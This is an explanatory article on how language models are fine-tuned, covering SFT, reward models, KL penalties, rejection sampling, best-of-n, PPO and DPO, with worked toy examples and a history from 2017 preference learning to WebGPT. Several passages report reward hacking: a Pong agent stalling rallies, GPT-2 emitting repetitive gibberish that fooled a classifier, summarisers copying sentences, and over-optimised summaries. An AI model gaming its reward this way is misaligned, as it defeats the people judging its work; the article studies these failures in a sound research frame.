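# Supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and the road to RLHF and DPO

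## What fine-tuning does to a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a pretrained or base model. Fine-tuning is the training that follows, usually on far less data, and it turns a model that continues text into one that does what a user asks. The main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers, rejection sampling, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). They all make some answers more likely and others less likely, but they differ in how they select the answers to make more likely.

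### A question put to a base model

Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with the same question about Germany, then Italy. This is a good prediction, because quiz questions on the web tend to appear in lists, but it doesn't answer the question. The example comes from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which also includes real output. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

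OpenAI's paying customers saw the same behaviour in GPT-3. Fortune (2022) reported that a customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back more phrases of the same kind. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing a task the user wants done. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, treats this as a mismatch of objectives. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of a web page, whereas the user wants a helpful and safe response to an instruction. Making a model bigger improves its predictions but does not by itself make it better at following instructions.

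The base model often still has the knowledge. Users learned to reach it by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was the right answer. For example, if a prompt contains two questions with their answers and then a third question, the likely continuation is another answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach anything new. Lambert holds a similar view, but only for light fine-tuning. Developers now spend much more compute on the later stages, and he doubts that "unlocking" will remain the right description there.

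### Supervised fine-tuning

The plainest remedy is to show the model good answers. People, or nowadays often stronger models, write answers to a set of prompts, and developers carry on with next-token training on those pairs. For a prompt x and a chosen answer y made of T tokens, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

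Here π is the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The loss is minus the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens, so lowering it makes that answer more probable. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. SFT also takes smaller steps. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

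As a toy example, suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and the base model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. People prefer them in the opposite order, and the reward, a score for quality, is 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D. (For the moon-landing prompt, A could be another request of the same kind and D an explanation that a child can follow.) The model's average reward is 1.0. If a labeler writes D as the demonstration, the loss starts at −log 0.1, or about 2.30 with natural logarithms. If D had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, their negative log probabilities would add up to the same 2.30. If the demonstration were A, the loss would start at only 0.92, because the model already gives A a higher probability.

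The change shows up quickly. An exercise accompanying Lambert's book fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples, and prints the model's output every 50 steps. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers that separate the speakers in a chat. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops when the answer is complete.

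*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, an older name for learning a task by copying an expert without a reward signal. SFT shares a known problem with this approach. During training, the model predicts each token from a person's correct text, but in use it predicts from text it has generated itself. One odd early choice puts it in a position that the demonstrations never covered, which makes the next choice more likely to be wrong, and the errors compound. The quality of the demonstrations also limits the model, because it is trained to reproduce them whether they are good or mediocre. Finally, a demonstration of one response carries no information about which of two other responses is better.

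### Human comparisons and the reward model

Comparisons supply that information, and people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model on such judgements. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, and it turns a prompt x and an answer y into one number, r(x, y).

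The link between numbers and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics for the outcome of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ to be

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With the toy rewards, people should prefer D to C 73% of the time and D to A 95% of the time. To fit the reward model, developers minimise

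L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

over all the pairs they have collected. A labeler who picks D over A adds only 0.05 to the loss. One who picks A over D adds 3.05, and training then narrows the gap between the two scores.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so rewards of 10, 11, 12 and 13 would predict the same choices as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards wouldn't change the loss. If an answer to one prompt scores 2 and an answer to another scores 1, we can therefore infer little about which is better.

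The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as a group of labelers preferring D to C, C to B and B to D. Lambert lists these preferences as one way practice departs from the theory. He adds that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Because the reward is a prediction of which answer labelers would choose, a wrong answer that looks right can earn a high reward.

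### KL divergence

Since the reward model is imperfect, developers who train a policy to score highly on it also limit how far the policy may move. They measure the distance from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

with the sum over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats. A real model has far too many possible answers to add up, so developers estimate the sum from answers that they sample. The usual objective in RLHF subtracts this distance from the reward:

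maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Three policies for the toy prompt show how much depends on it.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Average reward | KL in nats | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (reference) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (always D) | 3.0 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |

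At β = 1, the mixed policy scores highest, and always answering D scores worse than not training. At β = 0.1, always answering D scores highest of the three. Always answering D is fine if D is the best answer, but a poor choice if the reward model has scored D too high.

### Rejection sampling, in statistics and in language models

A simpler way to use a reward than reinforcement learning is to sample several answers and keep the best. Language-model researchers call this rejection sampling, a term borrowed from statistics, where it has a stricter meaning.

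In 1951 John von Neumann, in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, described how a computer could draw random numbers from an awkward distribution f on the interval from 0 to 1. The method uses a factor a small enough that a·f(x) never exceeds 1. The computer draws two uniform random numbers, X and Y, and keeps X if Y is at most a·f(X). Otherwise it discards both and draws again. The chance of keeping X is proportional to f(X), so the kept numbers follow f exactly. The share of draws discarded depends on the ratio of f's average to its peak, and if f has one tall spike, nearly all of them are discarded. Von Neumann also gives a simpler case of the same idea, which gets a fair toss from a biased coin. He tosses the coin twice, starts again if the two results match, and otherwise uses the first result.

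The draws need not be uniform. Suppose someone wants answers A, B, C and D to the toy prompt with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but can only sample from the base model, which gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratios of wanted to actual probability are 1/4, 2/3, 3/2 and 4. Dividing each ratio by the largest gives the probability of keeping that answer, which is 1/16 for A, 1/6 for B, 3/8 for C and 1 for D. Out of 1,000 draws, we would keep about 25 of the 400 As, 50 of the 300 Bs, 75 of the 200 Cs and all 100 Ds. The 250 kept answers split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, as intended, and the other three-quarters of the draws are discarded.

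With language models, nobody writes down the target distribution. In Lambert's analogy, the target is high-quality answers in general and the reward model is the filter. The method keeps the highest-scoring answer in each batch, with no random acceptance step, so C is kept only if the batch contains no D. It keeps an answer even when the whole batch is bad. The results therefore depend on the batch size, which in von Neumann's method affects only the waiting time. A version that uses a program to check each answer and keeps every correct one is closer to von Neumann's method, because the kept answers follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers.

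"Rejection sampling" refers to two practices. In best-of-n, the system generates n answers to each user prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers generate and score answers in advance, then run SFT on the best ones, so the fine-tuned model needs to generate only one answer per request. OpenAI used best-of-n in WebGPT, its 2021 question-answering system, but called it rejection sampling. Lambert covers best-of-n under a separate heading but still lists WebGPT among the users of rejection sampling.

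Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Developers choose prompts, often those from the first round of SFT, and draw 10 to 30 or more answers to each, sampling randomly enough that the answers vary. The reward model scores every answer, and the developers keep either the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Picking the best overall can leave some prompts out. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the top five answers overall include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Picking overall also compares scores between prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make those scores comparable.

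### Five methods on the same four answers

SFT needs a person to supply an answer. If the labeler writes C, training raises the probability of C and lowers that of the other three, without using the rewards. The model then answers C more often even though D is better. If the labeler writes a fifth answer that the model would hardly ever produce, training raises the probability of that answer just as steadily.

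Best-of-n uses the rewards to choose among sampled responses, but it doesn't change the model. If four draws come out as A, B, A and C, and C has the highest reward, the system returns C. The next user's draws still come from the same probabilities.

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, those same four draws would make C a training example, but not D, because D was never sampled. D might become one in a later round if the developers sample again from the updated model, because on-policy data (answers sampled from the model as it currently is) changes as the model does.

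Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm of the early RLHF systems, also trains on the model's own draws, but it learns from the poor ones too. A's reward is below the average of 1.0, so drawing A makes it less likely. C and D have above-average rewards and become more likely, with D getting the stronger push per draw. B's reward equals the average, so B gets no push of its own. PPO keeps each update small, and the KL penalty limits the total movement. Jiang and colleagues note that SFT can also be written as reinforcement learning, with an unusual reward. The demonstrated answer earns one divided by its current probability, and any other answer earns nothing. A demonstration of D would then earn a reward of 10 and a demonstration of A 2.5, so the demonstrated answers that the model is least likely to give have the strongest effect on training.

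DPO starts from a fixed list of judgements, such as that people preferred D to A and C to B. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample answers during training. It uses only which answer people preferred in each comparison, not the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3.

### The order of steps and the order of invention

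Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps: SFT on demonstrations, then a reward model on comparisons, then PPO against that reward model. Many later accounts present this as the natural sequence, and it makes sense as a pipeline because PPO needs a model whose samples are already worth comparing. However, researchers had applied reward modeling and PPO to language models before SFT on demonstrations became a standard recipe for following instructions. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it called RLHF "an existing technique", and the announcement's notes mention an earlier version, in service since January 2021, trained on demonstrations alone. Most of the other dates below follow Lambert's history.

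| Date | Development | Place in the three-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Von Neumann describes rejection sampling for random numbers | None |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues train game-playing agents on human comparisons; Schulman and colleagues publish PPO | Steps 2 and 3, outside language |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues apply reinforcement learning on human preferences to language models | Steps 2 and 3 |
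| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues use it for summaries | Steps 2 and 3 |
| January 2021 | OpenAI puts an instruction-following model trained only on demonstrations into service | Step 1 |
| 2021 | WebGPT returns the best of several answers | Step 2, with best-of-n in place of step 3 |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default on OpenAI's service | All three |
| May 2023 | DPO | Replaces steps 2 and 3 |
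| Autumn 2024 | Tülu 3 introduces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", where a program checks the answer | Step 3 without a reward model |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 puts rejection sampling and SFT between two rounds of reinforcement learning | Step 1 again, after step 3 |
| 2026 | Several developers train specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match them | After step 3 |

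## Learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2020

Researchers developed this kind of reward model to train systems on goals that are hard to write down, a broader problem than following instructions. Reinforcement learning had worked best where a program can compute the reward, as with the score in an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to write that reward as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough substitute may reward behaviour that nobody wants. They linked this difficulty to AI safety researchers' concern that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values.

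Researchers applied the method in three experiments, first to simulated robots, then to passages of fiction and then to summaries. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on all three.

### Robots and Atari games

There were two obvious ways to do without a written reward. One is demonstration, which fails when people can't perform the task themselves, for instance because the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. The other is to have a person score everything the agent does, but an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict a person's judgements, so that the person had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Their system ran three processes at once:

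1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person marks one clip as better, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the person's answers.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the totals for two clips. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. They averaged several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than asking about random pairs.

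The policy began with random behaviour and saw no demonstrations. The researchers updated it with two algorithms older than PPO: TRPO for the robots and A2C for the games.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) first used tasks that already had a reward function, which it hid from the agent and used to check the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small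 differences between tasks mean little.

The method was meant for tasks that had no reward function. The researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. They taught another simulated robot to run on one leg using 800 comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and the evidence for these results is video.

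The timing of the comparisons also mattered. If people compared clips only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the agent exploited what it had missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless identical rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep judging the agent's current behaviour throughout training.

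### Four writing tasks for GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. They moved to language partly for safety reasons, because people express complicated values in words and several proposals for supervising more capable systems, such as letting two systems debate before a human judge, require systems that can communicate with people. They also wanted better text, as researchers had found that training summarisers to maximise ROUGE, a score for overlap with a human-written summary, could make the summaries worse.

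Two of the tasks were to continue a book excerpt, one with positive, happy text and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and to summarise Reddit posts. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label users put on summaries of their own posts.

Labelers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options. The probability of picking an answer is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four rewards. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the toy answers A to D, labelers should pick D 64% of the time, C 24%, B 9% and A 3%. PPO then trained the policy on two million sampled outputs.

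For the style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. They also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time over one that had learned from an automatic classifier of product reviews. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

### The penalised reward

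PPO did not maximise the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each answer:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The second term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is β times the KL divergence, so this formula is the RLHF objective from the first section, written for a single answer. An answer's reward goes down if the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does, and up if less likely.

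Take the toy policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and set β to 1. D has a reward of 3, but the policy gives it four times its original probability, which costs log 4, or 1.39, and leaves 1.61. A has a reward of 0 and a quarter of its original probability, so it ends up with 1.39. B and C come to 1.41 and 1.59. The four penalised rewards are nearly equal, which means that training has little left to gain by moving probability from one answer to another. Ziegler and colleagues give the exact optimum:

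π_opt(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

For the toy prompt at β = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43, and all four penalised rewards are then 1.55. At β = 0.1, the optimum puts 99.99% of the probability on D.

Ziegler and colleagues tested training without the penalty, using the review classifier as the reward. The policy continued every excerpt with a line that began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier scored such text as 99.97% likely to be positive. It had been trained to tell good reviews from bad ones, but not to handle text that no reviewer would write. When the researchers added a bonus for varied output, the policy only produced more varied gibberish.

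The penalty outweighs the reward a policy can gain this way. Suppose the reference model gives each token in a 24-token string of gibberish a probability of one in 10,000. A policy that always wrote that string would be 24 × log 10,000, or about 221 nats, from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty would be about 22 points, more than the roughly 8 points the classifier gave the gibberish.

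They give three purposes for the term. It keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are still valid, and it discourages the policy from settling on one answer. In the style tasks it was also part of the goal, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. For these tasks they set a target distance of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description, and adjusted β automatically during training to hold it.

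The idea came from earlier work on dialogue, which both OpenAI language papers cite. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on signals such as the sentiment users expressed. They found that a KL penalty towards a pretrained model was critical, because nobody knows the true reward in a conversation and exploiting a substitute can make the model worse.

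### Copied sentences

Summarization went less well, as models trained on 60,000 human choices learned to copy. For Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences in their summaries came straight from the source, as did 98% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble and took sentences from further down. Labelers liked the summaries, as these head-to-head votes show.

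| Compared with | Share preferring the trained model, Reddit | Share preferring the trained model, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after SFT on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 after SFT, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, so it probably had not learned to summarise. The votes are better evidence of how the labelers judged than of how well the model summarised. The researchers instructed labelers to penalise inaccurate statements but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind. Of those from preference training, 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared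 with 8 and 19 from the supervised model, which paraphrased but often mixed up names and events.

Labelers also preferred copies to summaries that people had written, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which is quick, instead of reading for quality. The researchers needed labels quickly because they were retraining the reward model as the policy learned, and this made careless work hard to catch. The reward model learned the labelers' choices even though they weren't what the researchers had meant to ask for. The KL penalty didn't prevent this, since copied sentences are natural text.

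### A reversed sign

A cruder example came from the sentiment task, where a bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. Usually this would produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the policy towards the lowest scores from the reward model while keeping it close to natural language. The effective reward was −r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

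Labelers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reversed reward therefore gave such text the highest reward, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even after an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues note that the output was "maximally bad" rather than gibberish. They suggest a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, so that a labeler who sees such output could halt the training.

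The penalty kept this model fluent but could not correct a bad goal. A policy can stay close to natural language and still move towards the worst of it if the reward favours it.

### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarization with larger models and much more attention to the labelers. They chose summaries partly because their quality is hard to measure without human judgement. An invented fact in a summary does little harm and anyone can check it against the source, but they were concerned about later systems, whose errors they expected to become subtler and more dangerous as AI took on more important work. They hoped eventually to train systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate, perhaps with other AI systems helping the evaluators.

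"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) replaced continuous label collection with large batches of comparisons, retraining between batches. New labelers did paid practice, received feedback and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Before each comparison, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. On one subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

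Training went as follows.

1. **SFT.** The researchers filtered the TL;DR data down to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to predict the summaries.
2. **Reward model.** They started from a fine-tuned model and trained it on human choices between two summaries of the same post. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.
3. **PPO.** They started the policy from the SFT model and trained it on one million sampled summaries. They used the penalised reward with β = 0.05 and with the SFT model as π_ref.

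The main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons after PPO, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The PPO model with 6.7 billion parameters did better, winning about 65% even after a statistical correction for length. The correction was needed because PPO had made the summaries longer and labelers tended to prefer longer ones. Length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

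Copying no longer explained the results, because the larger PPO model shared slightly less wording with the posts than the supervised model did. The PPO model also summarized news articles well without training on any, and nearly matched a model trained on news summaries.

It's less clear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. The human-written summaries were casual notes by Reddit users, so beating them doesn't show that the models could beat a careful writer. More importantly, the PPO models benefited from thousands of hours of labelers' work that the supervised models did not receive. In a fair test, labelers would have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a test would have cost too much. PPO was also expensive, taking about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

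### Too much optimisation, and an alternative to PPO

The reward model also had faults. When a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model favored the improved version less than 70% of the time, while other people favored it 76% of the time. It also sometimes scored a post's title higher when the title appeared twice.

To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier one, using different values of β. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation people liked them less even as the predicted preference kept rising. This is called overoptimization, and later researchers measured it more systematically. One heavily optimised policy summarised a Reddit user's post about wanting to take up gymnastics with text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing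 gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It used much the same phrases for unrelated posts. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about, so this is a milder failure than GPT-2's gibberish. That policy had moved about 250 nats from the SFT model, compared with 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

The same researchers tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries from the SFT model. Its distance from the SFT model has a simple formula:

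KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 3.2 nats for 64 summaries and 5.2 for 512. At equal average reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, though PPO had moved further from the SFT model. PPO's advantage on this task was therefore that it generated only one summary per request instead of dozens or hundreds.

### How SFT became the starting point

The 2017 agents started from random behaviour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert's play before any training on preferences. They combined the two methods because, they argued, imitation alone cannot take an agent far beyond the human it copies, and learning from preferences alone also has difficulties.

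With language models, the supervised start was optional at first. Ziegler and colleagues trained their main summary models directly from GPT-2. For the style tasks, they first continued next-token training on a collection of books, which taught the model to write like a novel but included no demonstrations of the task. They also tested SFT followed by reinforcement learning on summaries. This combination had their best ROUGE scores and copied far fewer whole sentences, 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. Labelers still voted against it, as the table shows. Given how those labelers treated copying, the vote is weak evidence against starting from SFT.

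Among these experiments, the 2020 work was the first to start every reinforcement learning run from SFT on the task. Stiennon and colleagues did not argue for this choice at length, but they list several uses of the SFT model. It supplied the first summaries for labelers to compare, the starting weights for both the policy and the reward model, and a baseline for the evaluation. Their account of the KL penalty suggests another reason. The penalty keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, and most of the training comparisons involved only summaries written by supervised models or humans. A policy that starts from the SFT model therefore begins by producing the kind of summary that the reward model scores most reliably.

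"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) explained why training shouldn't stop at SFT. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from the choice of a different synonym. Human comparisons could correct this, once SFT had produced summaries good enough to compare.

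## WebGPT: where rejection sampling beat reinforcement learning

Stiennon and colleagues had found best-of-n and PPO about equally good for summaries. In 2021 OpenAI compared the two methods again on a harder task, answering open questions with the help of a web browser, and best-of-n did better. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, quotes what it finds and writes a paragraph-long answer with references.

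Most of the questions, such as why certain words count as bad, came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Checking the facts in an answer to such a question often takes expertise, even with a search engine. The references made the job manageable, because labelers only had to decide whether each claim was common knowledge or was supported by a reliable source that the model had quoted.

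### A browser made of text

GPT-3 reads and writes only text, so the researchers built a text-based browser. At each step the model gets a summary of the question, its past actions and the part of the page in view. It replies with one command, for example to search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage. The browser carries out the command and writes a new summary, which is the model's only memory of earlier steps. Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches a limit on actions or quotation length. The model then writes its answer using the question and the quoted passages.

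The program removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy people's answers. The model could send searches and follow existing links but could not fill in forms, so it couldn't edit Wikipedia to create a convincing reference. The researchers considered this risk very low for WebGPT, but they wanted stronger evidence of safety before more capable models got access to the web, even during training.

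### The data and the four training methods

A pretrained model hasn't been trained on the format of the browser's commands, so contractors provided 6,209 demonstrations in which they answered questions using a graphical version of the browser. They also provided 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing. Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

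Nakano and colleagues used this data in four ways, on GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters:

1. Behaviour cloning, which is SFT on the demonstrations. The model learned to predict the commands that people had issued.
2. Reward modeling. Starting from the behaviour-cloned model, they trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.
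3. Reinforcement learning. They trained the behaviour-cloned model with PPO on the KL-penalised reward, and stopped the largest model when it had moved about 12 nats.
4. Best-of-n, or rejection sampling in their terms, with 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and separate browsing for each answer.

### The results

Nakano and colleagues tested both ways of using the reward model against behaviour cloning alone, in models with 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the behaviour-cloned model's 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers 58% of the time. On the reward model's scale, where a lead of one point means winning 73% of comparisons, those are leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the behaviour-cloned model's score by about 0.13 points, so a gain of 0.75 would have taken nearly six doublings if the trend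 had continued.

Best-of-64 used more computation per question than PPO, because it browsed and answered 64 times and the PPO model did so only once. The researchers found that, for a fixed amount of computation per question, it was usually best to use some of it on extra samples, but not too much. They settled on 4 answers for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest. PPO still helped when there was only enough computation for one answer.

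Combining the methods, by drawing the samples from the PPO model, added little to best-of-n alone, so Nakano and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in the models they evaluated in most detail. Labelers preferred answers from the best of these, the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64, to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. We wouldn't expect a model that only imitates the demonstrators to exceed 50%, although it might by being more consistent than they are. Labelers also preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers put less weight on this figure, partly because many Reddit answers took little effort and people on the forum want original, simplified explanations, which the labelers weren't looking for.

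On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. The model did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The references are also a flawed training signal, because a model can earn a high reward by picking sources that labelers find convincing, even if those sources don't represent the evidence fairly.

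### Why best-of-n did better

Nakano and colleagues offer four explanations, without testing them separately. The simplest is that 64 attempts use more computation than one. A related explanation is that the web is unpredictable. A model that answers once has to choose a search before seeing the results, whereas best-of-n can visit many more websites and choose among its answers afterwards. Summarization doesn't have this problem, because the model has the whole source from the start.

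Another possible explanation is that the reward model, which was trained mostly on answers from behaviour-cloned and best-of-n systems, scored such answers more reliably than those of a PPO policy that had moved away from them. Finally, reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, requires hyperparameter tuning, so PPO may have done worse than it could have.

Two further reasons might explain why combining PPO with best-of-n gave disappointing results. Both use the same reward model, so best-of-n can exploit the same errors as PPO. PPO also makes a policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n has a narrower range to choose from.

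The researchers also tuned the supervised baseline, using human evaluations and the reward model's scores to choose the number of passes over the demonstrations and the randomness of sampling. This alone "closed much of the gap" they had first seen between behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning, so part of PPO's apparent advantage had come from an undertuned baseline. The reward model's score usually kept improving after the loss on held-out demonstrations had reached its lowest point, so stopping there would have given a weaker baseline.

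### How best-of-n changes the probabilities

The answers that users receive from best-of-n follow a new distribution, which we can calculate. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw has a reward no higher than that of answer y. All n draws have rewards no higher than y's with probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all of them fall strictly below y leaves the probability that y is the best:

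P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F⁻(y) is the probability that a single draw has a strictly lower reward than y. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with finitely many answers and no tied rewards.

In the toy prompt, A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. It returns D if at least one draw is D, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344.

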